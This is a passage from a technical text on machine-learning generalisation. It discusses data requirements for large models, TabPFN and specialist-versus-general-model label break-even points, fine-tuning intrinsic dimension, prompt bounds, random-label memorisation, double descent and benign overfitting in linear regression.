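Kim and colleagues also used eight averaged models of 300 million weights to generate new text, then trained a single model of the same size on this text and the original tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original tokens alone. A model with 300 million weights could therefore represent a much better rule than ordinary training had found. Much of the error at this size was not approximation error, so a larger model could do better even if it could represent no more rules than the smaller one.

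*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) took averaging further with models of 1.8 billion weights trained on only 100 million tokens, or 18 weights per token. The average of eight heavily regularised models, each trained separately for 32 passes, matched a standard baseline trained on about ten times as much data. Mandal and colleagues then saved many versions of a model during a single run, trained each version partly to imitate the one before, and used held-out text to decide how much each should count in the average. These changes raised the figure to 12.9 times. Most of the reduction in data came from regularisation and plain averaging, with a model far larger than a limit based on counting weights would allow.

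### How far tuning decides the result

The language-model results depend on tuning every size separately. When Kim and colleagues trained every model with the weight decay that was best for the smallest, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. When they instead used the smallest model's number of passes over the data for every model, the gains from size levelled off much sooner. Larger models needed stronger decay and fewer passes, while larger datasets needed weaker decay and more passes.

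Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed a small specialised collection of text with general text and found that the best number of times to repeat the small collection changed with model size. For a model with 520 million weights, repeating a mathematical collection eight times instead of sixteen lowered the loss and used less computing. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds batch size to the settings that need to be tuned together, and retunes the learning rate, weight decay and number of repetitions for each batch size.

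A comparison of large and small models at the same fixed settings reflects both the effect of size and how well the settings suit each model. Settings chosen for one model can make the other appear to need more data than it does.

Tuning also needs data. Kim and colleagues could compare settings on about four million held-out tokens. Holding out a tenth of a 100-example table gives only ten examples for comparison. A single mistake then changes accuracy by ten points, so the choice among dozens of settings would depend heavily on luck. Olson and colleagues avoided this problem by using one fixed recipe for all 116 datasets, and their networks still came within about two points of the forests on average.

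## Pretrained networks and specialists with few labelled examples

The networks in the equal-data comparisons all started from random weights. People with little data usually start from a pretrained network, one already trained on other data. The labelled examples for the new task are then only part of the data the network has learned from. Pretraining doesn't change the VC dimension, but it gives the network an inductive bias, and a good bias can replace many labelled examples.

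### How TabPFN learns to predict from small tables

TabPFN, the pretrained transformer from the rotation experiments, treats a whole dataset as one training example. Its pretraining repeats four steps:

1. A program draws a random recipe for making data, such as a set of random functions that link the columns of a table, and generates a table from it.
2. The program keeps the labels of some rows and hides the others.
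3. The transformer receives the table and assigns probabilities to the hidden labels.
4. Gradient descent changes the weights so that the correct labels get higher probabilities.

The weights then stay fixed. A user with a real table supplies the labelled rows and the rows to predict as a single input, and attention lets the labelled rows influence the predictions.

The best possible predictions on such synthetic tables average over all the recipes. A recipe counts for more the more often the program uses it and the better it fits the labelled rows. Training pushes the network towards this average. If most recipes produce simple relationships, the network will favour simple rules when it has few labelled rows, however many weights it has.

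According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, the first version had 26 million weights and handled up to 1,000 rows, and the current version has 220 million weights and handles a million rows. On a table with 500 rows, the current version has 440,000 weights per row.

### Results by table size

*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 real datasets. Its Elo ratings summarise how often each method beats the others, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. The table gives ratings from the Prior Labs report, which are comparable only within a column. LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are boosted trees, which add decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. RealMLP is a network trained from scratch on each table. For these four methods, the ratings are for averages of several tuned models.

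| Method | 500 to 10,000 training rows (36 datasets) | 10,000 to 100,000 rows (15 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1796 | 2293 |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1611 | 1788 |
| RealMLP | 1455 | 1608 |
| LightGBM | 1372 | 1572 |
| CatBoost | 1349 | 1600 |
| XGBoost | 1311 | 1534 |

On the smaller tables, TabPFN-3.5 leads the best boosted trees by 424 points, so it should win about 92% of comparisons with them. Its lead is larger on the larger tables, but this may only reflect less noise in the test scores. The report also gives the average reduction in error from switching to the best method for each dataset. In both size groups, this reduction is about nine percentage points smaller for TabPFN-3.5 than for the best trees.

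This lead is recent. In the 2025 leaderboard, LightGBM was ahead of the TabPFN version of the time by 1532 to 1414.

The Prior Labs tables have no results for linear models, but *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) includes logistic regression, on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Its metric is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a breast cancer dataset, a basic TabPFN scored 0.885, logistic regression 0.852 and CatBoost 0.830. A suitable specialist can still do better, as on another dataset where logistic regression scored a perfect 1.000 and TabPFN 0.952.

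*Beyond IID* (2026) compared eleven methods, including linear models, on 142 datasets with 100 to a million training rows each. Pretrained models did best on tables with fewer than 10,000 rows. They fell behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows, and on tasks where the test rows come from a new group, such as a hospital absent from the training data. The results by table size are the opposite of what VC reasoning implies, which is that the large network should lose on small tables and win on large ones. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap on large tables, but tuned networks trained from scratch still lead there.

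Prior Labs employs some of the researchers behind both benchmarks, so results from other comparisons are useful. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 outperformed CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults and on 6 of 7 about the size of losses.

### How many labels a small text model needs

A general language model can classify text from a written instruction, or prompt, without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot use. Because the weights and the prompt are fixed, the model applies a single rule to the task. A class with one rule has VC dimension zero and no estimation error, even if the model has billions of weights, so all of its avoidable error is approximation error.

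This reverses the roles in the VC comparison, because now only the specialist improves with more labels. Suppose the general model's avoidable error is a and the specialist's is ε + √(d/n), with constants dropped as before. If a is larger than ε, the specialist matches the general model at n = d/(a − ε)² labels. This number depends on the general model's avoidable error, not on its size.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured break-even points on eight tasks. Their specialists were BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained networks with a little over 100 million weights. They fine-tuned these networks (trained them further) on the labelled examples, repeating this 100 times with different data splits and starting weights. They used the general models, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, both zero-shot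 and with labelled examples in the prompt.

In the table, "average" is the number of labels at which the best specialist's mean score passes that of the best general model. "Safe" is the number at which the specialist's mean score minus one standard deviation is still higher than the general model's mean score plus one standard deviation.

| Task | Classes | Zero-shot, average | Zero-shot, safe | Examples in prompt, average | Examples in prompt, safe |
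|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 | not reached |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | not reached |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| Commands (SNIPS) | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 | not reached |
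| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

The paper's main figure is an average of 100 labels, which seems to cover all the models tested. For the best models in the table, the zero-shot break-even point averages 680 labels, with a median of 195. The same kind of specialist needs 30 labels on one task and 4,250 on another, so its capacity alone is a poor predictor of how many labels it needs.

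Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, used a stronger general model as their baseline. This was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. They compared it with three models they trained. The smallest was logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs. The others were DeBERTa-v3-large, a fine-tuned network of the same family as BERT, and Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, which they left fixed while training a small add-on called an adapter. The table gives the range of label counts within which each trained model clearly overtook Jev.

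| Task | Classes | Logistic regression | DeBERTa | Qwen with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 500–1,000 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | not reached | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question types (TREC) | 6 | not reached | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Home-assistant requests | 64 | not reached | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| General requests | 150 | not reached | not reached | 500–2,500 |

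The largest trained model needed the fewest labels and the smallest needed the most. With 100 labelled home-assistant requests, the Qwen model was 2.9 points behind Jev and DeBERTa was 62 behind. The Qwen model could already answer from the option descriptions, whereas DeBERTa had to learn each class from one or two examples.

In this study, tasks with more classes needed more labels, while in the earlier study they needed fewer. The strength of the general model can explain both patterns. Jev was weakest on hate speech, where specialists overtook it first, and strongest on the 150 general requests. On TREC, which both studies used, the average break-even point was 30 labels in the first study and about 765 for DeBERTa in the second. This is probably because Jev is stronger than the earlier general model, though the specialists and training settings also differed.

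Two features of the second study affect these counts. For both kinds of requests, every model chose from 18 to 22 options that always included the right one, which makes the task easier. The trained models also used hundreds or thousands of extra labelled examples to choose their settings. When Iqbal and colleagues drew these examples from each label budget instead, the ranges for logistic regression and DeBERTa stayed the same, but the Qwen model then only matched Jev on the 150 general requests.

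### Fine-tuning as a search near the pretrained weights

Fine-tuning can change every weight, so in principle it could reach any rule in the network's class. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of this freedom it needs. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, z is a list of k numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that turns those k numbers into a change to all the weights. They trained only z, and looked for the smallest k that gave 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. This k is the intrinsic dimension of the task for that network.

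For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, it was 207 on the paraphrase task MRPC and 774 on QQP, a set of question pairs. For the smaller BERT-Base, it was 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP.

A generalisation bound for this kind of training should count the k variables in z, not all W weights of the network. In the counting argument for ReLU networks, the polynomials would then have k variables instead of W, so the bound on the VC dimension falls from order W·L·log W to order k·L·log W. For any architecture, storing z as 32-bit numbers allows at most 2^(32k) rules. With 363,000 training pairs on QQP, the bound for finite classes then limits the gap between training and test error to 15 percentage points at 95% confidence. If all 355 million weights were free to vary, the limit would be about 10,400 points.

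On MRPC, which has only 3,700 training pairs, the margin is still 79 points, so even a few hundred free parameters are too many for a useful guarantee. The target of 90% of full fine-tuning accuracy is also lenient. About two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" scores about 67%, and a model that reaches 85% with full fine-tuning would need only 76.5% to pass.

Aghajanyan and colleagues point out that their bound applies only to networks trained through z. Nobody had proved that ordinary fine-tuning stays within such a small set of rules.

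Their measurements suggest how pretraining helps. When they pretrained a RoBERTa-Base network from scratch, its intrinsic dimension on six tasks fell as pretraining went on. Across existing models, larger networks tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, although their pretraining also differed. A larger network may therefore need to search fewer dimensions, even though its VC dimension is higher.

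Adapters are a more practical way to restrict the search. The most common method, LoRA, changes a weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) gives the number of trainable weights as r(a + b) for a matrix with a rows and b columns, where the rank r is the width of the thin matrices. At rank 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) cites an upper bound on the error of order √(r·a/n) for a square matrix, where n is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, the bound for this matrix drops below 100% only after 65,536 examples, so it cannot explain why an adapter does well with 100 labels.

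The amount of information in a fine-tuned model depends on the starting network as well as the task. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed trained adapters and recorded the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The file size for the same dataset differed between base models, and even the ranking of datasets by file size changed. We therefore cannot use one intrinsic dimension for a task across all networks.

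### Bounds for prompts

When a prompt is chosen from M prompts written in advance, the bound for finite classes depends on log M and not on the number of weights. The list of all possible prompts is far too long for this bound to be useful, but the bound can be made tighter for natural prompts by replacing log M with −log p, where p is the probability that a language model gives the chosen prompt.

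Akinwande and colleagues used this idea with thousands of examples in 2023 and obtained bounds within a few points of the test error. Madras, Safyan and Zhang tried it with at most 160 examples in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025). They searched for prompts that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech and chose the one with the lowest bound. They also raised p for suitable prompts by first telling the language model what the task was.

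The search found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a log-probability of −17.4. Its training error was 13.1% and its test error was 11.2%, with a published bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence. A search for accuracy alone found a much longer prompt, with a log-probability of −83.3. Its training error was lower, at 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1% and its bound was 163%. The difference in test error is within the margin of uncertainty.

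The bound of 46.8% may be too optimistic, because the paper's formula gives 61% for a training error of 13.1%, a log-probability of −17.4 and 160 examples. Both figures are far tighter than a VC bound would be for a network of this size, but they are still too high to reassure someone who wanted to use the classifier.

Much of the bound's looseness comes from accounting for the search over prompts. For a prompt written before anyone sees the labels, Hoeffding's inequality with 160 examples puts the measured error within about 10 percentage points of the test error at the same confidence.

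### Data used before the first label

Counting only the labels for the new task leaves out the pretraining data, which is most of the data used to train the network. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 for each weight of the 8-billion-weight version. This hardly matters to someone who can download the model and only has to label a few hundred messages. But the pretraining data still counts towards the total, so the success of pretrained networks with few labels does not show that large networks need less data overall.

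Some of the pretraining data may also overlap with the test data. Pecher and colleagues could not rule out that their general models had seen the benchmark datasets during pretraining. Llama 3 did about as well as the fine-tuned models on SNIPS but much worse on AG News and SST2, a difference they link to such exposure. Synthetic tables largely avoid the problem, although people still design the program that generates them. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs adjusted that program to produce more wide tables, grouped data and columns with many categories, all areas where *Beyond IID* had found that earlier models lagged.

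Pretraining also can't help on every task, because the worst-case lower bounds still hold. It can only change which sources of data are easy to learn from. On hate speech, Jev scored 51.4 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, while logistic regression trained on all the labels scored 64.5. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found a similar gap on records of terrorist attacks, where the best zero-shot model classified 65.9% correctly and the weakest fine-tuned model 72.9%.

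One difficulty is that labels often follow conventions that a general model has no access to. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the classifiers from 24 published papers with Jev. Fine-tuned models did better on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels. Jev matched the original method on some test sets where the label definitions drew on the annotators' guidelines, but did worse on many where they did not. The gap can be very small when the labels are few, broad and familiar. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) used four emotions and found that the best zero-shot systems scored about one point below fine-tuned models on average, though gaps of four or five points were still possible.

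Training on other data can make a network worse at a new task. Iqbal and colleagues tested Nimble-9B, the language model Qwen3.5-9B with an adapter trained on 2,676 synthetic decisions. With the same prompts, the adapter raised macro-F1 by 0.7 points on the 150 general requests but lowered it by 12 points on financial news. Nimble labelled 285 of 565 neutral sentences as positive, compared with 159 for Qwen without the adapter.

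## Networks that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well

Pretraining cannot explain every case where a large network predicts well from few examples. Linse and Martinetz trained image networks from random weights, and the networks labelled every training picture correctly and still did far better than chance on new ones. Statisticians long treated such a perfect fit as a warning sign, because real labels contain mistakes and chance variation, and a model that reproduces all of them has learned details that will not recur. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's advice that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

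### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much irrelevant detail a network can memorise. They used the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, and replaced every label with a random one. They trained standard networks on the random labels with the same settings they had used for the true ones. The table gives accuracy in percent for training without data augmentation. Only one column includes weight decay.

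| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Test, true labels, weight decay | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
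| Fully connected, one layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

With 24 to 35 weights per photograph, every network fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training time increased by only a small constant factor. Test accuracy was about 10%, the rate of random guessing. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

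Zhang and colleagues got similar results on ImageNet when they trained a larger network, Inception V3, on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with and without the usual protections against overfitting.

| Labels | Protections | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.2 | 77.8 |
| True | Augmentation | 92.3 | 73.0 |
| True | Weight decay | 90.6 | 67.2 |
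| True | None | 99.5 | 59.8 |
| Random | Dropout and weight decay | 91.2 | 0.1 |
| Random | None | 95.2 | 0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good prediction. Inception V3 memorised most of the random labels despite dropout and weight decay, and it still predicted far better than chance without any regularisation. But regularisation matters a good deal in practice, since the methods together raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 18 points. It can also prevent memorisation in some networks, as when weight decay kept the small AlexNet from fitting the random labels of CIFAR-10.

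### Which explanations the random labels rule out

A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples holds for every source of data, including one that labels photographs at random. With random labels, the small Inception network had no training error and a test error of 90%, so any such bound must allow a gap of at least 90 percentage points between training and test error. The bound is the same for the true labels, so it cannot explain why the gap there was only 14 points.

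Even if gradient descent reaches only a small part of the class, that part does not have low capacity, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. If it did, the gap would be small on every source, and the networks would have made many training errors on random labels, but they made almost none.

We can estimate the minimum VC dimension of the rules that training can reach in a two-class version of the experiment. Suppose training fits one random labelling of 50,000 images perfectly. If it could fit fewer than 5% of all labellings, the chance of this would have been less than 5%, so we can be 95% confident that it can fit at least 5% of them. By the fact behind the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a collection of labellings shatters at least as many subsets of the images as it has members. Subsets of fewer than about 24,800 images make up only 5% of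 all subsets, so the reachable rules must shatter some set of about that size or larger. There are therefore at most about two training examples per unit of VC dimension, whereas the explicit VC bound falls below 100% only when there are about five.

Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability has the same weakness. It measures the most that replacing one training example can change a method's loss on any input. This maximum doesn't depend on the actual labels, so it is the same whether a network is trained on true labels or random ones.

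The experiments do not rule out explanations that depend on the data. The same training procedure may produce networks with different properties depending on whether the labels follow a pattern. A bound can use such properties, for example the margin by which the network separates the classes or the size of its weights. The experiments also do not affect Bottou's count of LeNet5's patterns of mistakes, because he counted only patterns that training produced on correctly labelled digits.

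### The gap that noise forces

A separate argument requires no experiment. When labels are noisy, even the best possible rule has some test error, q. A model with zero training error has a generalisation gap equal to its test error, so its gap is at least q however many examples it is trained on, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note.

Suppose each CIFAR-10 label has a 20% chance of being replaced by one of the ten labels at random. Then 18% of the labels are wrong. A network that fits them all has a gap of at least 18 points between its training error and its error on new images with the same kind of noise, however many images it trained on.

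By contrast, uniform convergence makes the gap between training and test error shrink towards zero as the data grow, for any fixed class with a finite VC dimension. This is compatible with a persistent gap because a fixed network eventually has too little capacity to fit all the noise, so a method that always fits perfectly must use a larger class as the data grow. If the bound on the gap has the form √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the sample size, the gap can stay above 18 percentage points only if d is always at least about 3% of n.

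Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that such bounds are vacuous for models that fit noisy data perfectly. Strictly, a bound could exceed q and still be informative, but only if it were very precise. Suppose there are two equally common labels, q is 20% and the model's test error is 22%. A useful bound has to lie between 22% and 50%, so a bound that overestimates the gap by a factor of 2.3 is useless. More data cannot compensate for a poor constant in the bound here, although it usually can.

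The estimation error of this model may still be tiny, since its test error is only two points above the minimum. Fitting noise need not raise test error at all. If we change the best possible rule's answer only at the training inputs whose labels disagree with it, the new rule has zero training error. When inputs vary continuously, a new input almost never coincides with a training input, so the new rule's test error is still q. No learner can build this rule without already knowing the best one.

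### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues studied how test error changes as a model's capacity grows up to and beyond what a perfect fit requires. They kept the training data fixed and increased the number of adjustable weights. In one experiment, the model was a weighted sum of random waves, called random Fourier features, and training adjusted only the weights.

When the model was trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, its test error first fell, then rose as the number of waves approached 10,000, where it could just fit all the training data. At this interpolation threshold, the model did no better than guessing. With more waves, the error fell again and ended lower than at any point before the peak. This pattern is called double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the pattern, which is older than its name, to work by Manfred Opper three decades earlier.

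Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for a network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 digits. The peak came at about 40,000 weights (roughly 50 hidden units), which is the number of examples times the number of classes. This rule works poorly for ImageNet. It implies that a perfect fit would take about a billion weights, which would put many image networks below the threshold, but Inception V3 fitted 95% of random labels on ImageNet with far fewer.

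They attribute the second descent to how training chooses among perfect fits. At the threshold, essentially one setting of the weights fits the data, and those weights may be very large. Beyond the threshold, many settings fit, and the training method picks one with small weights, which usually gives a smoother function. In a small example with ten data points, increasing the number of random ReLU features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the norm of the weight vector from about 695 to 159, on a common scale, and made the fitted curve smoother.

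Small weights do not fully explain why models that fit their training data perfectly can still predict well. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST training data exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model on a very large set of fixed features, and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error to 0.6%, although the norm of the solution (the overall size of its weights) rose from 220 to 390. The norm can help compare solutions that use the same features, but it does not show which features suit the problem.

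### When the peak appears

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same pattern in modern networks. The researchers trained ResNet-18 at many widths for 4,000 passes over CIFAR-10, with 15% of the labels wrong. Test error peaked at about the smallest width that could fit the training set and was lower for the widest networks.

Data augmentation, more label noise and more training examples all moved the peak towards wider networks. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure capacity by effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error on average. They conjecture that increasing this complexity reduces test error when it is well below or well above n, and may raise test error when it is about equal to n. The VC dimension cannot locate the peak, because label noise moves the peak without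 changing the hypothesis class.

The conjecture is imprecise because it does not specify how far from n is far enough, and its 10% cutoff for "nearly zero" is a rule of thumb. Still, it correctly suggests that training time should matter, because longer training lets a network fit more examples. In large networks trained on noisy labels, test error fell, rose as the network began to fit every example, and then fell again as training continued.

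Label noise makes the peak much more visible. Without it, ResNet-18's test error only plateaued on CIFAR-10, though it still peaked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Stopping training when test error is lowest usually removes the peak, because the network never reaches a perfect fit. This may be why double descent is rare in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find double descent.

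### When more data raises test error

More training examples move the peak in test error towards larger networks, so a network that was well past the threshold can end up at it. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English and found that some sizes had a higher test loss with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000. For convolutional networks of certain widths on CIFAR-10, training on four times as many images did not improve performance. They saw no case in which extra data made performance worse when training stopped at the best moment.

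Such peaks may account for some of the ill-behaved learning curves that Yan and colleagues measured on tabular data.

### A linear example

The same peak appears in linear regression, where we can calculate it. Each example has p independent features with variance 1. The target is a weighted sum of these features plus noise of variance σ², and the squares of the true weights add up to r².

With fewer features than examples, least squares has one solution. With more, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is the minimum-norm solution. Its excess error is the expected squared error on new examples minus σ², the part that no rule can avoid. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give its value when n and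 p are both large:

excess error = σ²·p/(n − p) for p < n

excess error = r²·(1 − n/p) + σ²·n/(p − n) for p > n

The term with r² is the bias, the error that would remain without noise. With more features than examples, the data contain information about the true weights along only n of the p directions. The minimum-norm solution sets the weights to zero in the other directions, which loses a share 1 − n/p of the signal.

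The terms with σ² are the variance, the error from fitting noise. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) explains why the variance is so large near p = n. At that point, almost all of a new example lies in directions that earlier examples already cover. The model can fit the new example's noise only through the small part that remains, which takes very large weights. With many more features than examples, a large part of each example lies outside the directions the others cover, so small weights are enough.

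The table shows the result for 100 examples, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.1. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1. The exact values come from a formula that *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proved for Gaussian features. The last column is for ridge regression with the best possible penalty on the sum of squared weights.

| Features | Bias | Variance | Excess error, large-sample formula | Excess error, exact | Excess error, best ridge penalty |
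|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.31 |
| 146 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The exact error is infinite at 99, 100 and 101 features. With more features, it falls to a second minimum at about 146, then rises towards 1 as bias comes to dominate. It never falls below its lowest value before the peak. The model with 1,000 features fits the training data perfectly and noise adds almost nothing to its error, but it has learned almost nothing.

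The best ridge penalty removes the peak altogether. Hastie and colleagues show that it beats the minimum-norm solution at every number of features in this setting. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' language-model experiments, larger models improved steadily only with stronger weight decay. A peak in test error can therefore result more from too little regularisation than from too many weights.

The formula also shows that more data can increase the error. With 110 features, the excess error is 0.63 for 50 examples and 1.09 for 100. Nakkiran works through a case with 1,000 features and less noise (σ² = 0.01), where the formula gives an excess error of 0.19 for 900 examples and 1.00 for 990. Each added example reduces the bias, but near the threshold it increases the variance by more.

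### Chosen features and random features

Each row of the table describes a different problem, because the signal is spread over however many features the model has. Belkin, Hsu and Xu compare large and small models on one problem by fixing 100 relevant features and letting the model use only some of them. They take 40 examples, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04.

If the model's features are selected at random, the expected squared error rises from 1.04 with no features to infinity near 40 features, then falls to 0.67 with all 100. The largest model predicts best, although it has two and a half times as many weights as training examples.

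The result is very different if we know which features matter most. If the squared true weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the model adds features in order of importance, the error is lowest with 14 features, at about 0.12. The small model does better here only because its features are well chosen.

In other linear problems, the largest model is best even without feature selection. Hastie and colleagues study features that are all noisy measurements of the same few hidden quantities. Each added feature gives more information about those quantities, so the error can keep falling beyond the threshold as the number of features grows.

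### When interpolation does little harm

In the equal-variance example, the minimum-norm solution avoids harm from noise only by losing the signal. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this solution can fit noisy data exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. This depends on the covariance of the features, which describes how much they vary in each direction.

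Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal directions, the independent axes of variation in the features. Two "effective ranks" describe what remains after we set aside the k largest:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²/(λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

If all the remaining variances are equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. If a few directions dominate, both are smaller. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, the noise then adds

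σ²·(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*})

to the expected error. The first k\* directions behave as in ordinary regression, at a cost of k\*/n. The rest absorb the noise, and the cost n/R_{k\*} is small if there are many more of them than examples and their variances are not too unequal. To preserve the signal as well, r₀/n must be small, which means that the total variance must not be too large compared with the largest single variance. Interpolation does little harm when all three of r₀/n, k\*/n and n/R_{k\*} are small.

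The model with 1,000 equal-variance features fails on the signal because r₀/n is 10. Suppose instead that five features with variance 1 carry the whole signal, and we add 10,000 irrelevant features with variance 0.001. With 100 examples, r₀/n is 0.15. For any constant below 100 in the definition of k\*, k\*/n is 0.05 and n/R_{k\*} is 0.01.

With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.1 as before, the minimum-norm solution on all 10,005 features has an excess error of about 0.015, compared with about 0.005 for regression on the five useful features alone. Noise adds about the same error in both cases. The difference arises because the minimum-norm solution fits part of the signal with the irrelevant features. It fits the noise with 10,000 tiny weights on those features. On a new example, the irrelevant features are small and vary independently, so their contributions to the prediction largely cancel.

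In this example, the irrelevant features act much like a ridge penalty on the useful ones. Extra weights can therefore regularise a model, even though they only add capacity as measured by the VC dimension.

The condition can be hard to meet. If the covariance stays the same as the data grow and the variances fall off as 1/(k^α·log^β(k + 1)), interpolation becomes harmless only when α = 1 and β > 1. The condition is much easier to meet when the number of features is finite but grows faster than n, for example when the data have a few strong directions and a little independent noise in every feature. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that when k\* exceeds a certain fraction of n, the excess error stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance.

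These are theorems about linear regression. Hastie and colleagues point out that a very wide network behaves like a linear model if training hardly moves its weights from their starting values. Ordinary networks also learn their features during training, which the theorems do not cover.

### Whether a better capacity measure restores the U shape

Classical theory predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as capacity grows. Double descent contradicts this only if the number of weights measures capacity. Curth and colleagues argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that the number of weights does not measure capacity for several of the methods in Belkin and colleagues' paper.

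In their experiment with random forests, Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree until it fitted the training data, then added more trees. Both steps enlarge the model, but a larger tree fits finer details of the data, while averaging more trees smooths the predictions. The second descent begins where the experiment switches from enlarging the tree to adding more trees.

Curth and colleagues replace the number of weights with an effective number of parameters, defined for methods whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. They calculate it by averaging the squared length of the vector of label weights across predictions and multiplying by n, the number of training labels. It is higher for methods that rely heavily on individual labels than for those that average many.

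In the linear case with 100 examples, we can calculate this number for new inputs by dividing the variance by σ² and multiplying by n.

| Features | Effective parameters on new inputs | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 146 | 217 | 0.53 |
| 90 | 900 | 0.90 |
| 110 | 1,000 | 1.09 |

In this order, the error falls once and then rises. The model with 1,000 features is the simplest of the five, and it does badly because it underfits.

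However, the effective number of parameters does not determine the error. With 200 features the model also has 100 effective parameters, but its excess error is 0.60 instead of 0.10. The measure captures sensitivity to noise but not how much of the signal the model misses. It also depends on the fitted model, so it can describe a result but can't replace the VC dimension in a guarantee that holds before training.

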